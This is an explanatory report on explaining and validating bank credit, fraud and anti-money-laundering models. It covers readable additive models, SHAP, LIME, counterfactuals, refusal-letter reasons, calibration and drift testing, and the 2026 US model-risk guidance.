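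*What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) describes how software for boosted trees enforces monotonicity constraints. When splitting borrowers by their number of missed payments, the software rejects any split that would give the group with more missed payments a lower risk. It also limits the values that later splits can assign, so that they can't reverse the order. Every tree then satisfies the constraint, and so does their sum. Koklev constrained inputs only where the economic reasoning was clear, which meant three of eight inputs in one dataset and 41 of 64 in another. The constraints barely reduced accuracy on the largest datasets, but reduced it more on a smaller one with many constrained inputs.

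*A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* counts monotonic boosted trees as interpretable models. Rudin more accurately places models with this kind of constraint near the weak end of a spectrum of interpretability. The constraint guarantees that missed payments never help an applicant, but it doesn't show how much they hurt or how hundreds of trees combine to produce a risk estimate of 12%.

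People may also disagree about which direction is right. In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) asked seven data scientists, four of whom worked in finance, to examine an additive model of loan repayment. Its curve for debt showed the predicted chance of repayment rising as debts went from 0 to 3% of income, and falling once they passed 8%. Five of the seven found the early rise plausible, because people without debts may have little experience of borrowing. Two of those five still removed it, and one explained, "We do not want a model to punish people with no debt." Another kept it, and a fourth wanted to consult finance experts first. The curve couldn't settle their disagreement, but they might never have noticed the early rise in a black-box model.

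### Tracing a cluster of false alerts

Readable terms are especially useful when many false positives share a cause. Suppose a bank uses an additive model to detect money laundering and investigates every customer whose estimated probability is above 4%. One month, investigators close several hundred more false alerts than usual. An analyst ranks the terms by how much they added to those customers' scores and finds that the same two account for most of the increase. One typical customer's scores show what happened.

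| Term | Last month | This month |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | −5.5 | −5.5 |
| Regular salary | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| Transfers from unknown senders | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| Cash deposits | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Recently opened account | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total log-odds | −5.6 | −2.7 |
| Estimated probability | 0.4% | 6.3% |

The salary term rose by 1.0 and the transfers term by 1.9. Together they account for the whole increase of 2.9, so the analyst can ignore the rest of the model. She looks at the payments and finds that a payroll company has changed its labels, so the bank's system now treats salaries as transfers from unknown senders.

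The analyst could flatten the transfers curve, which would reduce this customer's probability to 1.0% and stop the alerts. But that would also lower the scores of launderers who really receive money from unknown senders. The bank should instead correct the way it reads the labels, rescore everyone the payroll company pays and close the false alerts together. If the labels had been right and the curve had contained a spurious jump, the analyst could have removed the jump without changing the other curves.

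A bank with a black-box model could make the same correction, but only if someone first suspected the labels.

Editing a curve carries risks. Wang and colleagues built a tool that recalculates a model's errors after each edit and keeps a log of the changes. In one example, they edited a model of pneumonia deaths so that patients over 100 no longer appeared safer than slightly younger ones. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.0004, but the edit produced two new false positives among the 28 patients it affected. A bank that edits a fraud model should therefore count errors among the affected customers as well as overall. One of the data scientists worried that people could add "whatever relationship they want" to a model. An auditor can find such changes in the log, but the log can't prevent them.

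### Objections and replies

A model with hundreds of terms may be hardly more readable than a black box. Thirty inputs give 30 curves and 435 possible pairs. Stripe uses more than 1,000 characteristics, which would give about half a million pairs. Nobody could keep even a hundred curves in mind at once, although *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) calls explainable boosting machines "completely interpretable".

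Rudin replies that a large model can still give short reasons. A lender might have hundreds of rules, each enough for a refusal, such as a recent missed payment combined with a high share of accounts in arrears. A refused applicant needs to see only the rule that applied. An investigator can also sort the terms behind one alert and read the largest. This answers the objection for individual cases, but anyone approving the whole model must still check every rule.

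Using fewer terms makes a model easier to read but can hurt people with unusual circumstances. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, found that additive models with very few inputs can miss patterns and treat rare groups unfairly. For example, a lender might drop rent payments because they change few scores, and then wrongly refuse reliable tenants who have no other credit history. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) proposes a compromise for people with short credit records, which adds a separate non-linear correction to a readable logistic regression and weights it by how uncertain the regression is. A lender can see how much the correction changed a score, but still has to explain the correction if it caused a refusal.

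Correlated inputs can make an individual curve misleading even when the model's predictions are good. Suppose that borrowers miss either both their card and loan payments or neither. One model might add 0.8 to the log-odds for each missed payment. Another might add 2.0 for the missed card payment and subtract 0.4 for the missed loan payment. Both add 1.6 and make identical predictions, but in the second model missing a loan payment seems to reduce the risk. A reviewer who changes the −0.4 to zero because it looks wrong will raise these borrowers' risk scores and may create new false positives.

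*Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) shows that penalizing correlated terms during training can reduce such cancelling effects without much loss of accuracy. The method works for additive models that can be trained by gradient descent, so it doesn't carry over directly to the trees in an explainable boosting machine. Rudin sees several equally accurate models as an advantage, because experts can choose the one that makes most sense. But a lender could also choose the one whose stated reasons are least embarrassing. Reviewers can partly protect themselves by reading the curves of strongly correlated inputs together, since the data determine their combined effect better than their separate effects.

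Publishing a model may also help criminals evade it. *GARG-AML against Smurfing* (2025) describes launderers who split large sums into smaller transfers to get around banks' rules. Rudin argues that people can game a model only if it was badly designed, and that improving a credit score should mean becoming a better borrower. Her argument works fairly well for credit, where paying bills on time improves both the score and the borrower's reliability. It fails for money laundering, because criminals can avoid detection by making smaller transfers while still laundering the same money.

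A better reply is that a bank can let its investigators, validators and supervisors read a model without publishing it. *TRACK* (2026), which presents a system for detecting money laundering, recommends access controls for this reason. The model would still be a black box to the customers it flags. Secrecy also may not protect a simple model for long. Rudin herself notes that a secret model with few terms is easier for outsiders to reconstruct, which gives vendors a reason to make their models complicated.

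## The case for explaining an opaque model after the fact

The main reason to keep a black-box model is that it may find patterns an interpretable one misses. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) observes that the most accurate models for large datasets are often hard even for experts to interpret. For example, a payment at 3 a.m. might be suspicious only if the shop and the delivery address are both new to the customer and the amount is just under a limit. A scorecard can capture that combination only if somebody thinks to include it, and an additive model with pairwise terms can't fully capture it. If such patterns are common, a bank that gives up its black box will miss more fraud, block more honest customers or both.

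Supporters of post-hoc explanation add that nobody needs the whole calculation. A developer wants to know whether the model has learned patterns that make no sense, and a validator wants to know whether it treats different kinds of customer sensibly. An investigator needs to know what to check in an alert. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, suggest that the person affected may want to understand the decision, contest it or get a different result next time. They argue that none of these aims requires knowing the model's internal logic. Even the small neural network they trained on three inputs had 941 weights, and a list of them would not help anyone who received it.

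### Shapley values: dividing up a prediction

Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, divides a prediction among the model's inputs. It uses the Shapley value, a 1953 formula for sharing a team's winnings among its players. Suppose a lender's model uses only card utilisation (the share of the card limit in use) and missed payments, and gives these predictions for one applicant.

| Inputs known | Predicted risk of default |
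|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Card utilisation only | 18% |
| Missed payments only | 14% |
| Both | 30% |

The applicant's risk is 30%, which is 20 percentage points above the starting figure of 10%. Her utilisation adds 8 points if the lender learns it first (from 10% to 18%) and 16 if the lender learns it second (from 14% to 30%). SHAP averages the two and credits utilisation with 12 points. Missed payments add 4 points when they come first and 12 when they come second, so SHAP credits them with 8. The two credits sum to the full 20 points.

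With more inputs, the method averages over every possible order. If v(S) is the prediction when only the inputs in the set S are known, and there are n inputs, the credit for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is what input i adds to the inputs already in S, and the first is the share of orderings in which exactly those inputs come before it. With two inputs, both weights are ½.

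On their own, the two inputs add 8 and 4 points, which would give a risk of 22%. The other 8 points appear only when the applicant has both problems, and SHAP splits them equally. No fact about the applicant makes an equal split correct. Lundberg and Lee defend it by proving that SHAP is the only additive method with three properties they consider desirable: the credits sum to the prediction, a missing input gets no credit, and an input's credit does not fall if the model changes so that the input matters at least as much as before.

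Most models can't run with an input left blank, so the software fills the gap with values from other borrowers and averages the predictions. A common shortcut ignores the applicant's known inputs when drawing those values, which can create impossible borrowers, such as one with a large card balance and no utilisation. The exact calculation also grows quickly, since ten inputs have 1,024 possible sets and 20 have over a million, so a model with as many inputs as Stripe's needs approximations. Even so, SHAP and feature importance, which ranks inputs by their influence, were the explanation methods UK firms used most in the Bank of England's 2024 survey, according to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues.

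### LIME: fitting a line around one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which requires only the ability to run the model. For an applicant with 85% credit utilisation, two missed payments and a predicted risk of 30%, LIME makes thousands of altered copies of her record, perhaps one with 80% utilisation and another with three missed payments, and runs each through the model. It gives each copy the weight e^(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from her real record and σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. A copy at distance σ gets a weight of 0.37, and one twice as far away gets 0.02.

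LIME then fits a linear formula, with only a few inputs, that minimises

Σ weight × (black box's prediction − formula's prediction)².

The result might be that risk rises by 0.4 points for each extra point of utilisation and by 5 points for each extra missed payment. These slopes hold only for applicants similar to this one. For someone with 20% utilisation, the formula would predict a risk of 4%, which may be very different from the black box's prediction.

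LIME and SHAP can disagree without either being wrong. If a model treats all credit utilisation above 80% alike, LIME finds a slope close to zero for a borrower well above that level, because small changes in her utilisation don't alter the model's output. SHAP may still attribute 12 points to her utilisation, because it compares her with borrowers in general.

LIME is the sort of imitation Rudin objects to, but each of its formulas imitates the black box only around one case, so no single formula could replace the whole model. LIME can also measure how well each formula matches the black box on the altered copies. Ribeiro and colleagues propose showing users that measure, and a bank could withhold any explanation that fits badly. This partly answers Rudin's complaint that people can't tell which explanations are wrong. But a good fit on the copies doesn't guarantee a stable explanation,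 and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list instability among the known limits of such methods.

LIME's speed limits where a bank can use it. In 2016, explaining one prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees took just under three seconds on a laptop. That is too slow for a card payment awaiting approval, but fast enough for a case in an investigator's queue or a refusal letter.

### Counterfactuals: finding a change that flips the decision

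A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the applicant's record that would have led to a different decision. In the example Wachter and colleagues give, a lender refuses someone who earns £30,000 and says that it would have offered the loan at £45,000. To find such a change, the software searches for an altered record x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where x is the real record, f is the model and y′ is the score the applicant needs. The first term penalises missing that score, and the second penalises moving far from the real record. The software raises λ until the altered record comes close enough to the target.

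The result depends on how the software measures distance. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each input by that input's typical spread and add up the results, so that pounds of income and missed payments are on a comparable scale. This measure also tends to change only a few inputs, which keeps the explanation short. When they used plain squared distances on data about law students, the search returned grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. With the adjusted measure, the search left grades unchanged and altered the entrance exam score.

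For every Black student in the examples, the counterfactual search also changed the student's race to white, which exposed the model's dependence on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that the model ignores race, because the search reports only some of the changes that would produce the desired prediction.

Applicants can't change their race or age, or erase a past default. The method for finding counterfactuals in *ElliCE* (2026) lets the lender bar changes to such inputs and restrict others to one direction, so that education can rise but not fall. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) also considers how changing one input affects others. An applicant who waits for two more years of account history, for example, will also be two years older. Even a possible change may be hard to carry out. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*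 (2026) cites the objection that counterfactuals tell people what to change but not how. For example, "earn £15,000 more" doesn't tell an applicant how to raise their income.

Some applicants can't make any change that would get them approved. Cheon and colleagues construct a small example in which the most accurate model refuses everyone aged 60 or over, whatever their savings. An explanation that mentioned savings would lead these applicants to save more without changing the decision. A search restricted to changes applicants can make would find none that leads to approval, and Cheon and colleagues suggest alerting the developers or a regulator in such cases.

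They also propose scoring each input by the share of possible changes to it that would get the applicant approved without separately changing any other input. In another of their examples, a 24-year-old has three loans and no guarantor. Cutting the loans to two or none would win approval, but cutting them to one would not, so the number of loans scores two-thirds. Having a guarantor scores 1 because adding one always works, and age scores 0 because changing it never does.

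The inputs with the largest attributions can be a poor guide to what an applicant should change. For one person whom a model refused on a public credit dataset, Cheon and colleagues found that each of the four inputs with the largest SHAP values either could not be changed or could not reverse the decision on its own. Changing income or the number of credit lines could have reversed it. SHAP divides the score among the inputs but does not search for ways to improve it. A lender that wants to tell applicants both why it refused them and what they could do next needs both kinds of method.

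### From attributions to the reasons in a refusal letter

US lenders that refuse credit must give applicants specific reasons or tell them they can ask for the reasons. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes how a lender can derive these reasons from a neural network. Nair, Feng and their colleagues all worked on model risk at the bank Wells Fargo.

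The lender picks a reference record that it would approve. It then replaces the reference's inputs with the applicant's, one at a time and in every order, and averages the change each input makes to the log-odds of default. This is the Shapley calculation again, with the reference record's values used in place of the unknown ones. The lender then ranks the inputs by their contributions and describes the largest in sentences.

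Nair and colleagues tested the method on simulated credit-card data. The lender refused anyone with a default risk above 25%. One applicant had a risk of 29.4%, compared with 1.6% for the reference record. After grouping related inputs, they broke down the gap between these two risks as follows.

| Group of inputs | Contribution to log-odds | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 1.925 | 59.4% |
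| Recent credit enquiries | 1.173 | 36.2% |
| Balances | 0.126 | 3.9% |
| Utilisation | 0.018 | 0.5% |
| Late payments | 0 | 0% |

The letter would say that the applicant's credit history is too short and that she has recently applied for credit too many times. The other contributions are too small to mention.

Grouping matters more for their second applicant, whose risk was 85.8%. The model had three overlapping measures of late payment, which separately accounted for 31%, 29% and 17% of the gap, while the length of credit history accounted for 27%. A letter listing the top four inputs would have given late payment as a reason three times. Grouped together, late payments accounted for 76% and appeared once. (The shares of the gap can add up to more than 100% because other inputs count in the applicant's favour.)

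Nair and colleagues accept any approved record as the reference, but the choice of record can change the stated reasons for a refusal. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated credit records and compared each refused applicant with 50 applicants who had narrowly passed. Choosing the 50 whom the model treated as most similar to the refused applicant, rather than 50 at random, changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants.

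| | Random comparison group | Similar comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Group's average card utilisation | 53% | 27% |
| Share of the group with a late payment | 54% | 100% |
| Contribution of late payments | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Contribution of card debt | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Total gap in log-odds | 1.76 | 1.75 |

When the applicant was compared with the random group, her late payments were the main reason for her refusal. Everyone in the similar group had late payments too, so the main reason became her card debt when she was compared with them. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was unusually large, but the choice of group mattered more than errors in the model across the whole simulation. When they replaced the model with the true formula behind the simulated data and kept the same comparison groups, the main reason stayed the same for 93% of applicants.

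Both answers describe the model correctly, but they suggest different remedies to the applicant. She can pay down a card within months, while a late payment stays on her record for years. US rules allow lenders to compare her with different groups, including applicants at or slightly above the passing score and all applicants. A lender could therefore choose whichever group produces the least awkward reasons. Choosing the group before scoring anyone, and recording the reason for that choice, would make this harder.

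The lender still has to put the result into words. A large contribution from "card debt" doesn't show whether the balance was too high or the limit too low, and an applicant would respond differently to each.

### Grouping false alerts by cause

A fraud or anti-money-laundering team can use the same attributions to find false alerts that share a cause. An analyst could use them to find the payroll company's changed labels even when the bank's model is a black box.

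The team calculates SHAP values for each alert that investigators closed as false, then clusters the alerts by those values instead of by the raw data. A nurse and a bus driver may differ in age, income and spending, but they will fall into the same cluster if the same inputs raised both their scores. For a sudden rise in alerts, the best comparison record is the customer's own record from the month before, because the attributions then divide the change in the score among the inputs. The results might look like this invented example.

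| Inputs that raised the score | False alerts | Alerts that led to a report | What the analyst finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing salary, transfers from unknown senders | 320 | 2 | One payroll company pays nearly all of them |
| Cash deposits, round amounts | 180 | 20 | Many market traders |
| No common pattern | 100 | 5 | Nothing in particular |

The bank can fix the first cluster by correcting the labels. It shouldn't dismiss the second cluster as a group, since one in ten of those alerts led to a report. The team therefore has to run SHAP and the clustering on the reported alerts as well as the false ones, or it may suppress a pattern that catches launderers. SHAP also explains scores only in terms of the model's inputs. It can show that missing salaries raised the scores, but an analyst has to open the accounts to find out why the salaries went missing.

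Some evidence suggests that SHAP explanations form clusters. *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (2019) found them "remarkably clusterable". In *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot* (2025), clustering by SHAP values separated four groups that were not apparent in the raw data, though the data were simulated. *Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection* (2021) recommends using explanations to check whether the inputs behind false positives make sense, but warns that data scientists may understand the output better than fraud analysts do. SHAP may be better suited to grouping alerts than to judging them one at a time. In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) found that it gave no significant benefit when people judged individual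 alerts.

### Explaining one decision and explaining the whole model

All three methods explain one decision at a time, which is what applicants and investigators usually want. Validators and supervisors need to know how the model behaves across all its cases. A common way to get this overall view is to average the size of each input's SHAP values over many customers and rank the inputs by that average.

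Ranking inputs by the average size of their contributions can understate those that matter to only a few applicants. If a past bankruptcy adds 3.0 to the log-odds for 1% of applicants and has almost no effect on the rest, its average contribution is about 0.03. An input that moves everyone's score by 0.1 will rank above it, even though bankruptcy is the main reason for refusing the people who have one. The average size also omits the direction of the effect, so a validator can't tell from the ranking whether a long credit history helps or hurts applicants.

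Ribeiro and colleagues pick a small set of cases for a person to read that together cover the inputs that matter most across the data. Reading individual explanations can expose faults that don't show up in accuracy figures. One of their models sorted online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism and got 94% of its test cases right. Their explanation method, LIME, showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. The test posts had the same headers, so relying on them raised the model's score. A fraud model could go wrong in a similar way if its training data included a field that investigators fill in only after they confirm a fraud.

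Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation includes an oddity of this kind. The applicant with the late payment had a credit history of more than 24 years, and this long history counted against her by 0.40 compared with the random group. They had built the simulated data so that people with short histories were less risky when they used much of their card limits. A validator who saw the same result in a real model would need data on who defaulted to check whether the pattern was genuine, because the attribution alone can't show that.

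A further difficulty for supervisors is that they usually see the explanations the bank has chosen to produce. *Project Noor* (2025), a page from the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub, describes a prototype that would let supervisors check for themselves how transparent, fair and robust a bank's model is. The Hub's Hong Kong centre leads the work with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. Banks would remain responsible for explaining their models, and the project doesn't aim to set standards. The page, last updated in August 2025, lists the project as ongoing and reports no results, so Noor is not yet evidence that such tools work.

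### Language models and payment histories

SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals work best when a model has a short list of named inputs and always gives the same output for the same record. Large language models, which a bank might use to read a customer's file and judge whether an alert looks suspicious, often have neither property. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues explain that these models choose each next word partly at random from the likely candidates, so the same input can produce different answers.

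An analyst could still adapt LIME's approach by deleting one sentence of the file at a time. A change in the verdict could be due to the deletion or to chance, so the analyst would have to run each version many times and compare how often the model answers "suspicious". If it gives that answer in 70 of 100 runs with a sentence about cash deposits and in 40 of 100 without it, the sentence probably matters. This method shows which sentences affect the verdict but not how the model reaches it, and a long file would need thousands of runs.

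Other methods examine a language model's internal workings, which a bank may be unable to access if it rents the model from a supplier. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a finding by Singapore's financial regulator that there are few established ways to explain the output of generative models. For a decision as serious as reporting a customer, a bank would do better to have the language model gather the evidence and a person or a simpler model weigh it.

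A model trained directly on payment histories might take 600 transactions in order as its input, with no ready-made item called "missed payments". SHAP could give each transaction a tiny share of the score, but nobody could use the list. The bank could instead group the transactions into categories such as salary, rent and cash withdrawals, and calculate one contribution for each. With six groups, the exact calculation takes only 64 runs of the model for each comparison record.

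The groups have to match how accounts work. Sudjianto and Burakov always change a card's balance, limit and utilisation together, because changing one alone would describe a card that can't exist. Payment histories have many more such links. If the software deletes a year of rent payments but leaves the account balance as it was, the model will score an impossible account, and the difference from the original score will mean little. Counterfactuals also have to describe future changes, since customers can't change payments they have already made. For example, a customer might be able to act on "three more months of regular salary would lead to approval".

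## The case for testing what the model gets right and wrong

An explanation of a model's decision can be accurate even when the decision is wrong. A lender might correctly tell an applicant that her short credit history caused the refusal, even though most people with such histories repay. The lender can only discover that mistake by comparing the model's predictions with whether borrowers later repaid.

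Some researchers and supervisors give measured results more weight than explanations. They think a bank can rely on a model whose outputs nobody can fully explain, as long as it performs well under independent testing and other safeguards are strong.

### What a bank would owe in place of an explanation

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, writing in a personal capacity and not for the Bank for International Settlements, propose a way for regulators to apply this view. Developers would first have to justify choosing a complex model by showing how much better it performs than simpler challenger models, including on very different inputs. If its performance were "unambiguously and significantly better", a regulator could let the bank use it even though it fell short of the usual explainability standard. They argue that banning such models would stop banks from using tools that manage risk and serve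 customers better.

As a condition of the waiver, the bank would have to test the model's stability often, sometimes through outside testers, and monitor its outputs. It might also need better data controls and closer human oversight. Circuit breakers could halt the model automatically in extreme conditions. If the model could seriously harm consumers, the bank would have to be ready to stop using it as soon as a relevant flaw appeared.

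The proposal responds to existing rules that rate complex models as riskier and so require the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain. But Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would grant waivers only where the gap in explainability is "limited", and they don't say how to measure the gap. Deep neural networks might therefore not qualify, even though waivers would be most useful for them.

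### Putting a fraud model through validation

Suppose a bank wants to replace its old fraud rules with a black-box model. The bank plans to block every card payment with an estimated fraud probability above 4%, the break-even point if a false decline costs $20 and a missed fraud costs $480. A team that had no part in building the model must decide whether it is good enough.

The validators first test the model on payments made after the period covered by the training data. If the developers had trained the model on payments from January to June and held back a random tenth of those months for testing, one gang's payments would fall into both parts, and the model could do well by recognising the gang. Payments from September are a harder test. The validators wait until December to run it, because cardholders need time to notice and dispute charges. They also fix the 4% threshold in advance,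 so that nobody can pick whichever threshold gives the best results.

Of the million payments in September, 1,000 turn out to be fraudulent. (The example assumes that the bank knows every outcome, but in practice it wouldn't know the outcomes of payments the old rules blocked.) The validators group the payments into bands by predicted probability of fraud, add up the probabilities in each band to get the predicted number of frauds, and compare it with the actual number.

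| Predicted probability | Payments | Predicted frauds | Actual frauds | Actual fraud rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | 940,000 | 94 | 95 | 0.01% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 50,000 | 150 | 155 | 0.31% |
| 1% to 4% | 7,000 | 140 | 140 | 2% |
| 4% to 20% | 2,000 | 200 | 120 | 6% |
| Above 20% | 1,000 | 500 | 490 | 49% |

The model would block the 3,000 payments in the last two bands, of which 610 are fraudulent. Its recall is 61%, its false positive rate is 0.24% and its false alert share is 80%.

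Calibration is good except between 4% and 20%, where the model predicted 200 frauds and only 120 occurred. Chance alone would rarely move the count more than about 26 from the prediction. If the model overstates the risk by the same ratio throughout the band, a payment it scores at 5% has a 3% chance of being fraudulent, so the bank loses money by blocking it. The developers can correct the probabilities without changing how the model ranks payments. The validators should then check the correction on October's payments, since September's can't provide an independent test.

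Overall error rates may conceal large differences between customers, so the validators also split the results.

| Type of payment | Legitimate payments | Wrongly blocked | False positive rate | False alert share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At home, customer for six months or more | 899,100 | 1,150 | 0.13% | 77% |
| At home, newer customer | 79,900 | 640 | 0.80% | 80% |
| Abroad | 20,000 | 600 | 3.0% | 86% |

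A legitimate payment abroad is more than 20 times as likely to fail as one made at home by an established customer. The false alert shares barely reflect this difference. Part of it may be justified, because 150 of the 20,150 payments abroad were fraudulent, a rate about 11 times that for established customers at home. The validators need a separate calibration table for payments abroad. If only 3% of those scored at 10% turn out to be fraudulent, the model exaggerates the risk of paying abroad. The validators should also take into account how many groups they compare, because with 50 groups and the usual 5% significance test, two or three will look bad by chance.

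The next step is to test a challenger, here an additive model whose curves people can read. When it blocks the same number of payments as the black box, it catches 580 frauds, 30 fewer. Both models catch 540 of the frauds, the black box alone catches another 70, and the challenger alone catches another 40. Given those disagreements, the difference of 30 has a margin of error of about 21. At the bank's costs, the black box's advantage is worth $15,000 per million payments, with a plausible range of roughly $5,000 to $25,000. The bank can compare that sum with the cost of the extra checks an opaque model needs. The regulator would judge whether the advantage is large enough to justify a waiver.

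The validators then change the model's inputs. Raising a purchase from $99 to $101 should seldom alter the decision, and if it often does, the model's cutoffs are arbitrary. They also blank out the data on customers' devices to simulate a failure of the outside supplier's system. If the model then blocks 12,000 payments instead of 3,000, the bank knows before the first outage that it needs a fallback.

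Finally, the model scores live payments for two months while the old rules still make the decisions. This can expose faults that don't appear in stored data. For example, the training files may contain every declined attempt in the hour before a payment, while the live feed runs ten minutes late and misses the burst of attempts that often comes just before a fraud. The trial can't show how criminals will respond to the new model, because the model isn't blocking their payments yet.

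### Monitoring for drift

Once the model is making decisions, the payments it sees may change, and so may the methods of fraud. Banks often track the first kind of change with the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ),

where eᵢ is the share of cases in band i at validation and aᵢ is the share now. Suppose the validators divided September's payments by amount into four bands of 25% each, and by March the bands hold 15%, 20%, 30% and 35%. The four terms are 0.051, 0.011, 0.009 and 0.034, which add up to about 0.105. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large shift.

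The index is less useful for fraud scores because nearly all payments score close to zero. If the shares in the top two bands of the calibration table both doubled, the bank would block 0.6% of payments instead of 0.3%, but the index would be only about 0.002. The bank should track the share of blocked payments separately.

Even a large shift in the index doesn't mean that the model has got worse. If payments abroad tripled in August and the error rates in each group stayed the same, the number of wrongly blocked payments would rise by almost half. The model can also get worse without a shift in the index if criminals change their methods while the mix of payments stays the same, and this will show up only in later disputes.

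The bank should decide in advance what results would make it act. For this model, the list might look like this.

| What the bank checks | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Share of payments blocked, every hour | Above 0.6% | Switch to the fallback automatically and investigate |
| Stability index of the main inputs, every week | Above 0.25 | Check the data feeds and repeat the tests |
| Predicted and actual frauds in each band, every month | More than 25% apart for two months | Recalibrate |
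| Advantage over the challenger, every quarter | Gone for two quarters | Replace the black box |

The last trigger makes sense because a bank that accepts a black box for its better performance has no reason to keep it once that advantage is gone. The bank also has to keep the challenger or the old rules in working order so that it has something to switch to.

### Checking alerts a second time

A bank can't test its anti-money-laundering model against customers' disputes, but it can check its investigators' verdicts by having a separate team reinvestigate a random sample of alerts from the beginning. The team doesn't see the model's score or the first verdict.

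Suppose the second team examines 400 alerts and finds 340 of them false. The estimated false alert share is 85%, and its 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 400) ≈ 0.035,

or about 3.5 percentage points. To halve the margin, the team would have to examine 1,600 alerts.

Comparing the two sets of verdicts tells the bank more.

| | Second team: false | Second team: suspicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
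| First investigator: false | 332 | 28 | 360 |
| First investigator: suspicious | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 340 | 60 | 400 |

The teams agree on 91% of the alerts, but the first investigators had closed 28 of the 60 (47%) that the second team found suspicious. The margin of error on that percentage is about 13 points because 60 alerts is a small sample.

The second team can be wrong too, especially if its members learned the job in the same department. The sample also contains only alerts the system raised, so finding launderers it missed requires testing activity that fell below the alert threshold.

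### Testing a model the bank can't open

Much of this testing only requires running the model, so a bank can apply it to a vendor's product. US guidance from 2011 accepted that banks might have to rely more on sensitivity tests and benchmarks when a vendor withheld information, according to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues. Japan's regulator allows validation based on the best available information. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates, however, treats a vendor model as unfit for use if the bank doesn't fully understand it.

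The vendor's own test results are a poor substitute for the bank's. They may be averages across hundreds of banks, and a model that works well overall may work badly for a bank whose customers are mostly migrants who send money home. Vendors may also update their models without much notice. A bank can check for updates by keeping a fixed file of a few thousand old payments and rescoring it every week. If the scores change for a model that is supposed to give the same output for the same input, the vendor has changed something, and the bank should repeat its tests.

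US supervisors are reconsidering how closely banks must watch their suppliers. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* describes a plan to replace their 2023 guidance, which the agencies think banks have applied too broadly. Under the new guidance, banks would match the intensity of their checks to the risk of each supplier relationship and could accept some remaining risk where reducing it is impractical. Comments were due by 16 November 2026.

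### The US guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026, three US banking agencies issued joint guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's version, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) (SR 26-2), replaces both the general guidance from 2011 (SR 11-7) and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued its version as *Model Risk Management* (2026). That version also withdraws the OCC's handbook on model risk and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

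The guidance divides validation into three parts. To assess conceptual soundness, validators examine the model's design, assumptions and data, along with the developers' own tests. Outcomes analysis compares the outputs with what later happened, as the calibration table does. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change. All three depend on "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts with the knowledge and independence to find faults and the standing in the bank to get them fixed. Validators who spotted the error in the 4% to 20% band but couldn't make the developers correct it would not be providing effective challenge.

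Conceptual soundness is the hardest part for a black box, because there may be no theory of why its calculation should work. In its text, the Federal Reserve accepts that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for some models than evaluating theory. A bank could therefore support a neural network with SHAP values and a comparison to a challenger model. The text sets no standard for how good that evidence has to be.

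The guidance also doesn't set an enforceable standard. A bank that ignores it won't face supervisory criticism for that alone, though supervisors can still act if poor control of model risk leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and to smaller banks that are unusually exposed to model risk.

The guidance also excludes fixed rules that aren't based on statistical, economic or financial theory. That probably leaves out many of the rules that raise money-laundering alerts, and it would leave out a bank's equivalent of Michigan's logic trees. The withdrawn 2021 statement, quoted in IBM's *The evolution of OCC expectations for model risk management*, was broader: "regardless of how a BSA/AML system is characterized, sound risk management is important". (The BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act, the main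 US law against money laundering.) The new guidance leaves banks to choose suitable controls for whatever it doesn't cover. Michigan's experience suggests that banks should validate these fixed rules anyway.

The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners, which calls AI "super intelligence", the government's new term. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports the OCC's warning that one round of validation may not be enough for systems whose outputs vary or whose behaviour changes with updates and prompts. A bank that uses a language model to sort alerts would have to repeat its tests after every update.

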